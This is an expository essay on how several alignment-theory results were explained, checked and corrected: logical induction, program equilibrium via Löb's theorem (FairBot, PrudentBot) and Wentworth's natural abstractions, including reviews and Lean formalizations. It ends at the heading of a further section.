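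"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and on day n anyone may buy or sell shares at that day's prices. A "deductive process" publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a rule that places orders each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

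The definition also needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. Call a world *plausible on day n* if it makes every sentence true or false, respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything published by day n. Let W(Hₙ) be the value in world W of the cash and shares a trader has accumulated by day n. The trader **exploits** the market if the set

{ W(Hₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

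has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a **logical inductor** over a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

These gains only have to be possible, so a trader can exploit a market without ever receiving a payout. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the deductive process later outputs "at least one of these is true", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

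One technical condition is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. The sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why. It is true and worth a dollar at any price below 50 cents, and worthless at 50 cents or more. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. If the orders change smoothly from buying to selling, the trader does nothing at some price. The construction of a logical inductor relies on this. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then searches the rational numbers for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

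### A digit priced at 30 cents

Suppose a new sentence appears each day, stating that a particular remote digit of π is even. In the long run, half of these sentences are true, and no efficient method can pick out a subsequence with a different share of true ones. But the market prices every new sentence at 30 cents.

A patient trader buys one share, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and only then buys another. It gains 70 cents on a true sentence and loses 30 cents on a false one. After 100 bets, 50 of them on true sentences, it has made 50 × $0.70 − 50 × $0.30 = $20. After 1,000 bets it has made about $200. A bad run at the start might cost a few dollars. But because the share of true sentences tends to one half, the total grows in the long run, so it never falls below some fixed amount and has no upper limit. The trader therefore exploits the market. A logical inductor's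 price for these sentences must approach 50 cents.

A trader who bought a share every day would not meet the definition. Suppose the sentence from day n settles on day n². By day 10,000, the trader has spent $3,000, but the deductive process has settled only 100 of the sentences, about 50 of them true. In one plausible world, all the unsettled sentences are false and the trader is down $2,950. This possible loss grows without bound.

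The patient trader avoids this but is extremely slow. If it first buys on day 2, its bets settle on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit faster than those in their proof sketches, but the criterion includes no deadline for correcting a price.

### Guarantees without deadlines

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems that are hard to prove. The criterion implies that a logical inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. A logical inductor also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities, and to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones.

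However, these results describe what happens eventually, and another theorem in the paper shows how little they require on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to zero, or if someone ruins its prices for the first billion days. The authors called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, names two things the theory lacked: upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task. A computer scientist could therefore understand the criterion perfectly and still have no use for it.

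### How readers got the short version

In its 2016 announcement, *New paper*, MIRI suggested that readers start with an abridged version. The full paper is also easy to read selectively. The appendices, which hold most of the proofs, start on page 79, and the authors invite readers to skim or skip the section on notation. Many theorems come with a sketch of a trader who would profit if the theorem were false. For example, the price of any sentence must settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one.

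The vocabulary also helps. "Price", "share" and "trader" mean roughly what they mean in ordinary life, so a newcomer can often guess why a theorem holds. "Infradistribution" has no everyday meaning to guess from. The technical parts of the 2016 paper use equally forbidding terms, such as "generable divergent weighting", but nobody needs them to state the criterion. Because readers could learn the main idea before the notation, the paper's length and strange notation didn't keep them from understanding it. But philosophers and logicians had also been discussing the problem of logical induction for decades, so the comparison with infra-Bayesianism can't show how much of the difference came from the writing.

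Outsiders noticed the paper quickly. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) introduced it to readers of the n-Category Café, a mathematics blog, on 19 September. Two days later, *Logical Induction* (2016) appeared in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a preprint series for complexity theorists. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed a discussion on Shtetl-Optimized, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Critch (2016) presented the work to a logic seminar at the University of Pennsylvania in November. The abstract for a University of Cambridge talk, also titled *Logical Induction*, says it is nearly quoting "their abstract", so the speaker was probably not one of the paper's authors.

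*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is the formally published version. It appeared at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, and takes up only 15 pages of the proceedings. To save space, it leaves all the full proofs to the long paper. Its acceptance is therefore good evidence that referees found the idea worthwhile, but weak evidence that anyone checked the mathematics.

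Xu later wrote *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* for people without much mathematical training. One commenter had understood the criterion but got lost in details such as continuity, and needed the guide to see how the algorithm worked. Another later guide, *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, was meant to accompany the whole paper and explain it in more detail, including the mathematics the paper assumes, but its author didn't finish it.

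Another commenter thought Xu should have mentioned defensive forecasting as a precursor. In that older method, a forecaster chooses each probability so that a given betting strategy can't gain from it. The 2016 paper does credit an earlier learning algorithm based on prediction markets and describes its results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

### From beliefs to choices

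The first extensions were forum posts, and four appeared within about a month. *Universal Inductors* replaced logical sentences with infinite strings of bits. It assumed readers knew the full paper and stated several claims without proof. Appel and Kosoy later used a similar market in their learning algorithm for robust bandits.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer went further and asked how an agent with limited computing power should choose. Suppose one option pays 60 cents and another pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. A sensible agent takes the 60 cents, but standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible.

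In their theory, the agent faces one decision after another and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates of its rewards must not exceed what it receives on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must have grounds to reject it from following its advice repeatedly and finding that the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The winner chooses the option, pays what it promised and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

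They test the theory on a problem that a perfectly informed agent can't solve. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would see that B was worth more, and would choose B instead. A bounded agent that follows the hypothesis "choose A and expect 50 cents" always gets the 50 cents, so it must come to expect at least that much. B pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent learns to choose A almost every time.

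This work takes its general design from logical induction, but by the standard set out earlier it only partly builds on the 2016 result. Its authors considered giving a logical inductor's probabilities to an ordinary utility maximizer but decided against it, because such an agent can't form sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took the options it rejects. They wrote new definitions instead, and their main theorems don't rest on the 2016 ones. They only conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with some added randomness. Demski was at MIRI, while Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, so the approach had at least reached academic computer science.

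### A dispute about the definition

A funder commissioned an outside review of logical induction, but the closest public scrutiny seems to have come from people around its authors. Diffractor, who later co-wrote the infra-Bayesianism sequence, found an odd consequence of the criterion. A logical inductor's prices approach a limit as it thinks for longer, but a market that used those final prices from the first day would not be a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change.

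The argument uses sentences about an endless string of bits that the axioms don't constrain. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possible sentences describing the first m bits is true, so their prices must add up to $1, and at least one costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. A trader goes through all these sentences in order, each day selling the previous day's shares and buying a dollar's worth of the next. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about the first ten bits, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which would be worth at least $1,024 in some plausible world. For 20 bits, the shares would be worth over $1 million. The trader's possible gains have no limit, although it may never collect any of them.

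Diffractor concluded that the criterion was too strict and suggested two ways to weaken it. A commenter who had worked with Benson-Tilsen on a similar construction pointed out that a version of the example using statements of arithmetic included impossible combinations, and explained how to fix it. The commenter also sketched an argument that one of the suggestions wouldn't work. This counts as checking, but the commenter already knew the subject well.

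Years after the paper, a reader of Xu's guide asked whether Diffractor's result undermined the theory. Abram Demski replied that he found it puzzling but far from damning. He thought the paper's mistake was to emphasize the wrong version of its criterion. The definition refers to a single deductive process, so a market could satisfy it without learning if someone had built in the right answers for one particular list of theorems. The 2016 algorithm is interesting because it works for every deductive process, and Demski thought the paper should have focused on that. He also recalled an unpublished theorem, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, about a weaker criterion that unchanging prices can satisfy. If a method has to work for every deductive process, the same methods satisfy the weaker criterion and the original one, so Diffractor's example matters much less.

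Notation is a poor explanation for why this took so long. The paper builds on a framework that Demski published in 2012, and he could certainly read it. The universal property was also easy to see, because the main theorem covers any deductive process and the construction takes the process as an input. None of the paper's theorems is false, so a referee could have checked every line and missed the problem, and a Lean formalization would have passed with the same definition. Finding the problem required asking which markets satisfy the definition, and publishing an answer to that question earns little credit.

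Even then, Demski gave the answer only in a reply to a question under a beginner's guide, and he wasn't sure he remembered all the theorem's technical assumptions. When the reader asked him to write it up, he said he should, but that he had a lot of other things to write up. He still hadn't done it when someone asked again later.

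## Program equilibrium: one idea discovered several times

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so under standard game theory both should defect, and they get 1 each when they could have had 2.

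This changes if each player submits a computer program that chooses for them and can read the other program's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Economists, computer scientists and alignment researchers each worked out that both programs can cooperate in such an equilibrium. Nearly all of them used ordinary game theory, so strange notation probably doesn't explain why they missed one another's work.

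### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the code no longer matches, so the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 1.

Such a program has to contain its own text without becoming infinitely long. Howard showed how to do this in plain English and then in 37 lines of BASIC. His English instructions end with a passage in quotation marks. Someone following them checks that the other text starts with that passage and then repeats it in quotation marks, which is true only of an exact copy of the instructions.

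He also imagined a tournament of five of these programs and five that always defect, with each program playing every other once. A self-recognizing program scores 8 points against its four copies and 5 against the defectors, totaling 13. Each defector scores 9.

Howard recognized a weakness in this approach: someone who adds a few spaces to one line gets a program that recognizes only its own copies, so two players with the same plan can end up defecting against each other. He suggested comparing only the part of the code that plays the game, but that part still has to match exactly. In AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a phrase promising cooperation. He doubted that this made sense on reflection, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program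 that can't do much computation.

A more natural idea is to simulate the opponent and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

### Löb's theorem

A program could also look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. The search requires a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

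Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. Surprisingly, then, to prove φ in PA, it is enough to prove in PA that *if* φ has a proof there, then φ is true.

The argument uses a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so PA can also prove that L has one. Combining these gives a proof of φ, and by assumption φ is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, φ is true. That is what L means, so this reasoning proves L. L therefore has a proof, and φ follows.

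*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

### Two programs that search for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied the theorem to a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Since PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

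The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Write □A for "A has a proof in PA".

1. If A has a proof, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A. PA can prove both of these from the programs' code.
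2. PA can therefore prove that if A and B both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each part. So PA can prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "A and B".

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do rather than on their source code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

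The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The same argument now applies to defection, although CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. Two CupodBots defect against each other, according to the table of outcomes in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

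FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof showing that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. When the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's own search for a proof fails. PA can't prove this without the added assumption that PA is consistent, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger system that includes that assumption.

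| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

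### Who knew about whom

Howard credited the setting to the economist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. According to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result as Howard in 1984, in an unpublished article called "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard discovered this just before his own paper went to print and had time only to add a note at the end.

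Sixteen years later, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz presented the exact-copy program again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and named the concept. He also proved a much more general theorem. In any game, programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could get if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. The programs do this by punishing anyone who submits a different program.

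Tennenholtz's rediscovery may not have been fully independent. He mentions that "Howard and Danielson" had discussed conditional moves, and he cites the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in a footnote. "Howard" is probably J. V. Howard, although Nigel Howard had published a theory of conditional strategies in 1971. Tennenholtz doesn't credit anyone else with the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites a section of a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein alongside Tennenholtz's general theorem, but only for comparison, so the citation doesn't establish how much of the theorem Rubinstein already had.

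On LessWrong, people called the idea "quining cooperation", after the trick that lets a program contain its own text. In 2012, Vladimir Slepnev wrote in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* that he had just found Tennenholtz's paper and two later ones by accident. He and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc, had both searched for earlier work without finding these papers. Slepnev blamed his keywords. He thought one of the papers had come up while he was looking for work on decisions with limited computation time. He called the episode a "mini-crisis of faith" that gave him a new appreciation of academia.

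By January 2014, Barasz and colleagues, including LaVictoire, could cite Binmore, McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz. They credited Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. That proof does seem to have been new, since Slepnev had found no academic version of it. But academics had already noticed that relying on exact copies is fragile, and three of them had tried to fix this by looking for combinations of actions consistent with both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues objected that there are often several such combinations, or none.

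Notation explains hardly any of the repeated discovery. Howard wrote his program in English, and Tennenholtz's is three short lines long. Slepnev's forum write-up, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, uses standard terms such as "strategy pair" and "best reply". Anyone who knew one version and opened another would have recognized the idea within minutes.

They didn't read the other versions because the names were different. Howard called his program MIRROR, Tennenholtz wrote about program equilibrium, LessWrong had quining, and Barasz and colleagues renamed the program CliqueBot. The inventors of infra-Bayesianism similarly missed an economists' update rule. Unfamiliar names can keep researchers from reading each other's work even when they would find it easy to read, and clearer notation wouldn't help with that. One commenter under Slepnev's post advised reading papers for their discussions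 of background, and someone replied that skipping introductions had "bitten me several times already". Still, McAfee's article was unpublished, so better keywords might not have helped Howard. The idea is also short enough that reinventing it may take less time than finding it.

### Programs that have to stop

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, so it may never finish. Barasz and colleagues wrote that versions of Löb's theorem with limited proof lengths were well known to logicians, and left the details to the interested reader. Critch worked out those details in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019.

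Two bounded FairBots, which check only proofs of up to k symbols, cooperate when k is large enough. Both would defect if the proof they need were longer than k symbols, but that proof can refer to the search through possible proofs without writing it all out. It mainly has to mention the number k, and a number around a million takes only 20 binary digits.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a method that needs no logic. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain stops after about 100 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and all the others copy it. The program also cooperates with FairBot, even though the two work in different ways. However, it cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent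 that always defects. Oesterheld presented the program as an improvement on Tennenholtz's and published it in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had printed Howard's paper 30 years earlier.

Others have since taken up the subject. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives its own derivation of FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games between programs that read each other's code. Alignment researchers had connected their version to an existing concept by 2014, much earlier in its development than happened with infra-Bayesianism. But program equilibrium is also far easier to explain, so the early connection can't be the only reason others took it up.

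### A mistake and its correction

Readable notation didn't guarantee careful checking. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which sounds right because such an opponent never defects.

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues showed that it is wrong. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. If the program defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is automatically true. So a proof that the program defects would also yield the proof it searches for, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once it can search long enough proofs. The correction takes a few lines and uses the same theorem as the 2022 paper's main results. The mistake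 was in an example, which readers may have had less reason to check than a theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CupodBot, which the 2022 paper had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The argument needs a proof system that treats the two actions alike, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to do so.

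They checked all of this in Lean, along with the bounded form of Löb's theorem. Critch had assumed that the length of a proof verifying another proof grows at most linearly with the length of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system and showed that it is enough. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but a reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library has to examine only ten definitions. These definitions cover things like the length of a proof and what a program plays, and they are much easier to compare with their intended meaning than a definition of "agent" would be.

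There are other formalizations. A. M. Berns had already put the 2014 agents into Lean without limits on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers nine programs and the 45 pairings among them. The paper proves the outcomes by hand, and an AI system then proved 40 of them again on its own.

Some outcomes remain unknown even with Lean. If a program cooperates only because its search for a proof failed, a bounded FairBot has to prove that the search failed before it can cooperate with that program. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit as the failed search. Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that it can't, then repeated the analysis assuming that it can.

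## Natural abstractions: when proofs are sketched rather than dense

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, writes posts that newcomers can follow, using toasters and pieces of string as examples. He studies abstraction, the process by which a mind reduces something complicated to a short summary. Infra-Bayesianism came with full proofs that few people could get through, whereas Wentworth left many of his definitions and proofs as sketches. Readers could easily learn what he believed but had trouble telling how much of it he had proved.

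### The hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds tend to summarize the world in similar ways. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he split it into three claims: many kinds of agents converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use those same ones, and the abstractions come from information that is relevant far from its source. One of his examples is a turning gear, where any small patch is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear turns. Nobody could work out the exact motion of one atom from a distant patch, and no mind tracks it.

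He also points to how quickly young children learn words. There are so many ways to divide all possible images into apples and non-apples that a child with no preference among them would need impossibly many examples. Children need one or two, so they must start with some idea of what sort of thing has a name.

People care about trees and windows, and hardly at all about quantum fields. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers may be able to find those concepts inside a neural network and use them to describe human goals. Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge on the same concepts.

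### Two theorems

The Telephone theorem takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth models the whole world as such a game. Let M₁ be the original message and Mₙ the nth one, with each message depending only on the one before. Write P(M₁ | Mₙ) for the probabilities that someone who hears only Mₙ should give to each possible original. Then

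P(M₁ | Mₙ) − P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) → 0 as n → ∞.

Late in a long game of telephone, one more whisper makes almost no difference to what a listener can infer about the original message. Information about that message can't increase from one player to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become tiny. In a physical system, the messages might be successive layers of air around a toaster, which carry information about its temperature.

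Wentworth's string example shows how information can survive repeated copying. Suppose someone cuts two new strings to match a first one, with a random error of about 1 mm each, and throws the first away. They do the same with each new string, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, and a typical one differs from the original by about 4.5 mm. But their average is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it.

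The other result extends a theorem from the 1930s. To estimate the mean and spread of a normal distribution, a statistician needs only the number of measurements, their sum and the sum of their squares. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient because it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. The normal distribution belongs to the exponential families, which have a sufficient summary whose size stays fixed as the sample grows, as Dudley explains in *Exponential families* (2013). By the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which *KPD is a weak obstruction* describes, only these families have this property, provided that the measurements are independent and their possible values don't depend on the parameter.

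Wentworth dropped the assumption of independence. In his generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, the variables X form a network in which each interacts directly with only a few others. Suppose a summary much smaller than X keeps everything X reveals about the parameters Θ. Then

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · h(X) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ)) · (a few exceptional factors).

Here Xᵢ is a small group of neighbouring variables, gᵢ is a list of some numerical features of that group, and U(Θ) gives each feature a weight. The factor h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the exceptions, the sum of the features contains all the information in the data about Θ.

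Wentworth wanted this form because it is compact. A full table of probabilities for 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries, but a computer could store a list of features and weights. He hoped to show that natural abstractions generally lead to distributions of this form. He put the dense mathematics in a separate post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, and advised most readers to skip it.

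### What the reconstruction supplied

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published the first full proofs about 18 months later, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). Chan proved the Telephone theorem, Lang proved the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, and Jenner wrote most of the post. They checked their understanding with Wentworth in person. In another post, Wentworth had written that he would mostly ignore certain subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but nobody had done so.

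Wentworth had already given fairly detailed sketches of both proofs. A reader had commented under *The Telephone Theorem* that Wentworth's argument assumed the information eventually stops decreasing, when it might keep decreasing more and more slowly. Chan's proof covers this case. However small an amount is chosen, the total information still to be lost eventually falls below it. An earlier message then adds almost nothing to what a later one reveals about the original, so the two lead to nearly the same predictions. Chan also made "nearly" precise by showing that the predictions approach a limit, in the sense that the chance of their differing from it by more than any fixed margin shrinks to zero.

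Lang stated the second theorem for both directed and undirected networks. Wentworth had written down only the directed case, though his method also worked for the undirected one. Some technical conditions still needed clarifying.

Jenner and colleagues also learned of errors that readers of the posts could not have known about. Wentworth had publicly mentioned a proof connecting natural abstractions to the exponential form, but he told them privately that the proof had failed and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false. He also told them that his proof sketch for another theorem, about resampling variables, was incorrect.

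Their post makes it possible to separate what Wentworth had proved by March 2023 from what he hoped was true:

| Claim | Status in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Predictions about a source settle down with distance | Proved, in the limit of infinite distance |
| If a small summary exists, most of the distribution has exponential form | Proved, apart from some technical conditions |
| Natural abstractions lead to exponential form | Wentworth's proof had failed |
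| Summaries of distant things are small | No theorem |
| Abstractions are distinct and don't blend into one another | No theorem |
| Different minds learn the same abstractions | No theorem |

The last three rows contain most of what makes the hypothesis interesting. Wentworth regarded it as mainly an empirical claim, so missing theorems don't show that it is false. But more than three years after starting the work, he had published no major experiments either.

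Even the proved results may not apply to everyday concepts. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it before it reaches another galaxy. A theorem about infinite distance therefore covers the wrong case. The definitions also depend on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each carries information about the other, so the system contains redundant information. If the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. One critic wasn't convinced, because physicists often find the centre of mass a reasonable description.

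### How conjectures came to look proved

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a technical appendix by Jenner and colleagues, uses the Telephone theorem as a case study of how readers go wrong. Wentworth usually stated the theorem in terms of a function fₙ(Mₙ) that carries the surviving information. This function is another name for P(M₁ | Mₙ), the full list of probabilities for the original message, but a reader who has just seen the toaster example will probably imagine something like a temperature. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the list is short or meaningful. If every player repeats a million random letters perfectly, the theorem still holds, and fₙ(Mₙ) carries as much information as the original message.

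Wentworth sometimes made this mistake himself, citing the theorem as evidence that distant parts of a system interact through a small summary. He once called that claim "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet addressed the size of the summary. He later agreed that he had been overexcited.

Wentworth also described the surviving information as carried by quantities that are exactly equal from one layer to the next. In the string example, the average lengths at successive stages become arbitrarily close but are never exactly equal. The original post has a section on this exception, but his summary in a project update left it out, so anyone who read only the update would have learned a false version of the theorem.

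Loose statements are also harder to refute. One counterexample can disprove a precise claim, and people can then look for a way to repair it. If a claim has several possible meanings, a critic has to disprove each of them, and the author can always reply that he meant something else.

### How much precision early theory needs

Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality. He already believed the theory needed to deal with finite distances and approximate relationships, but he didn't yet know the best way to do it. Fully formalizing the infinite version would have meant proving theorems about definitions he expected to discard, so he wrote sketches at the level of detail he thought would carry over to the final theory.

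He also thought academic habits were a poor guide. Academics have an incentive to make their work easy to defend, so they add assumptions that turn a sketch into a full proof, even when those assumptions don't match reality. They prefer experiments that are hard to criticize to ones that would teach them more. He wanted to find the right pieces quickly and explain them clearly enough for others to help. He did not prioritize making mistakes easy to find in mathematics he expected to replace, and he thought a defensible proof could wait until he had all the pieces.

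This argument gained some support two months after the critique, when Wentworth proposed a replacement for the Telephone theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023). The Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, so months spent proving it rigorously in 2021 would have gone into a result he later replaced. Jenner and colleagues similarly warned in their appendix that a better framework might make some of their own suggestions for further formalization obsolete.

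One of the three answered Wentworth in the comments. He conceded that he had put things into past papers purely to make them defensible, and agreed that formalizing the wrong setting doesn't help much. But he thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results faster, even if Wentworth never had to convince anyone else. People can avoid academic overcaution and still spend years on important problems without producing anything concrete enough to use. He also guessed that Wentworth's style of argument would work well for very few people in the long run.

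The finite case is the best evidence for this answer. Wentworth acknowledged that it was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts, and that his critic's instincts might be better than his own. Stating the results precisely would have shown earlier how much they depended on taking a limit.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating precise statements and complete proofs as the same thing. Wentworth has a strong case against writing complete proofs too early, because they take months and may soon be useless. His case against labelling each claim as proved, sketched or guessed is much weaker, since the labelling takes only a few minutes and would have prevented most of the misreadings in the appendix.

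### Soares's minimal examples

Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's agenda, published his own review 12 days after the reconstruction. He had once pursued a similar idea and wanted Wentworth to succeed. Soares had questioned Wentworth at length, both online and during a journey of about 36 hours that they shared. He would reduce an abstract claim to the smallest example that could show whether it was true.

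Wentworth claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than individual agents, partly because a market can turn down a sure gain. In Soares's version, an alien offers a market made up of Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Each would have been $2 richer if they had accepted both deals. Soares pointed out that two capable people would accept both, or agree in advance to share the proceeds, so the example doesn't show anything special about markets. Soares had made the objection several times in abstract terms without getting it across, but Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

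Soares found a more serious problem in how Wentworth was using the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Wentworth had been assuming that if the parameters Θ were few, a small summary of the data would exist, but the small summary is a premise of the theorem. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, yet no summary of fixed size keeps all the information the data contain about it. Wentworth admitted that he kept confusing the two conditions and called this a great big gap. Soares found it by asking what the theorem was supposed to explain. A complete proof wouldn't have exposed the gap, because the theorem is true.

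Soares complained that Wentworth's mathematics was suggestive at best and didn't support what he said about it in English. One commenter, who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress, had a different impression, because Wentworth had always told him that the mathematics wasn't robust yet. Readers who couldn't ask Wentworth directly had to guess from his posts how confident he was.

### Less attention than before

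In a later review of the reconstruction, one of its authors stood by the critique but doubted that it had been especially useful or influential. It was partly meant to correct many newcomers' overly optimistic view of the agenda, and by then people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The author guessed that this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Newer subjects had also become popular, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do. Others might have quietly become more pessimistic about the theory.

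None of these guesses involves the writing being hard to understand. The reconstruction was at least useful as an explanation. Another reader reported returning to it repeatedly because it was the first single post that could make people understand Wentworth's work.

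## A natural-latents theorem: refuted by readers, then proved by machine

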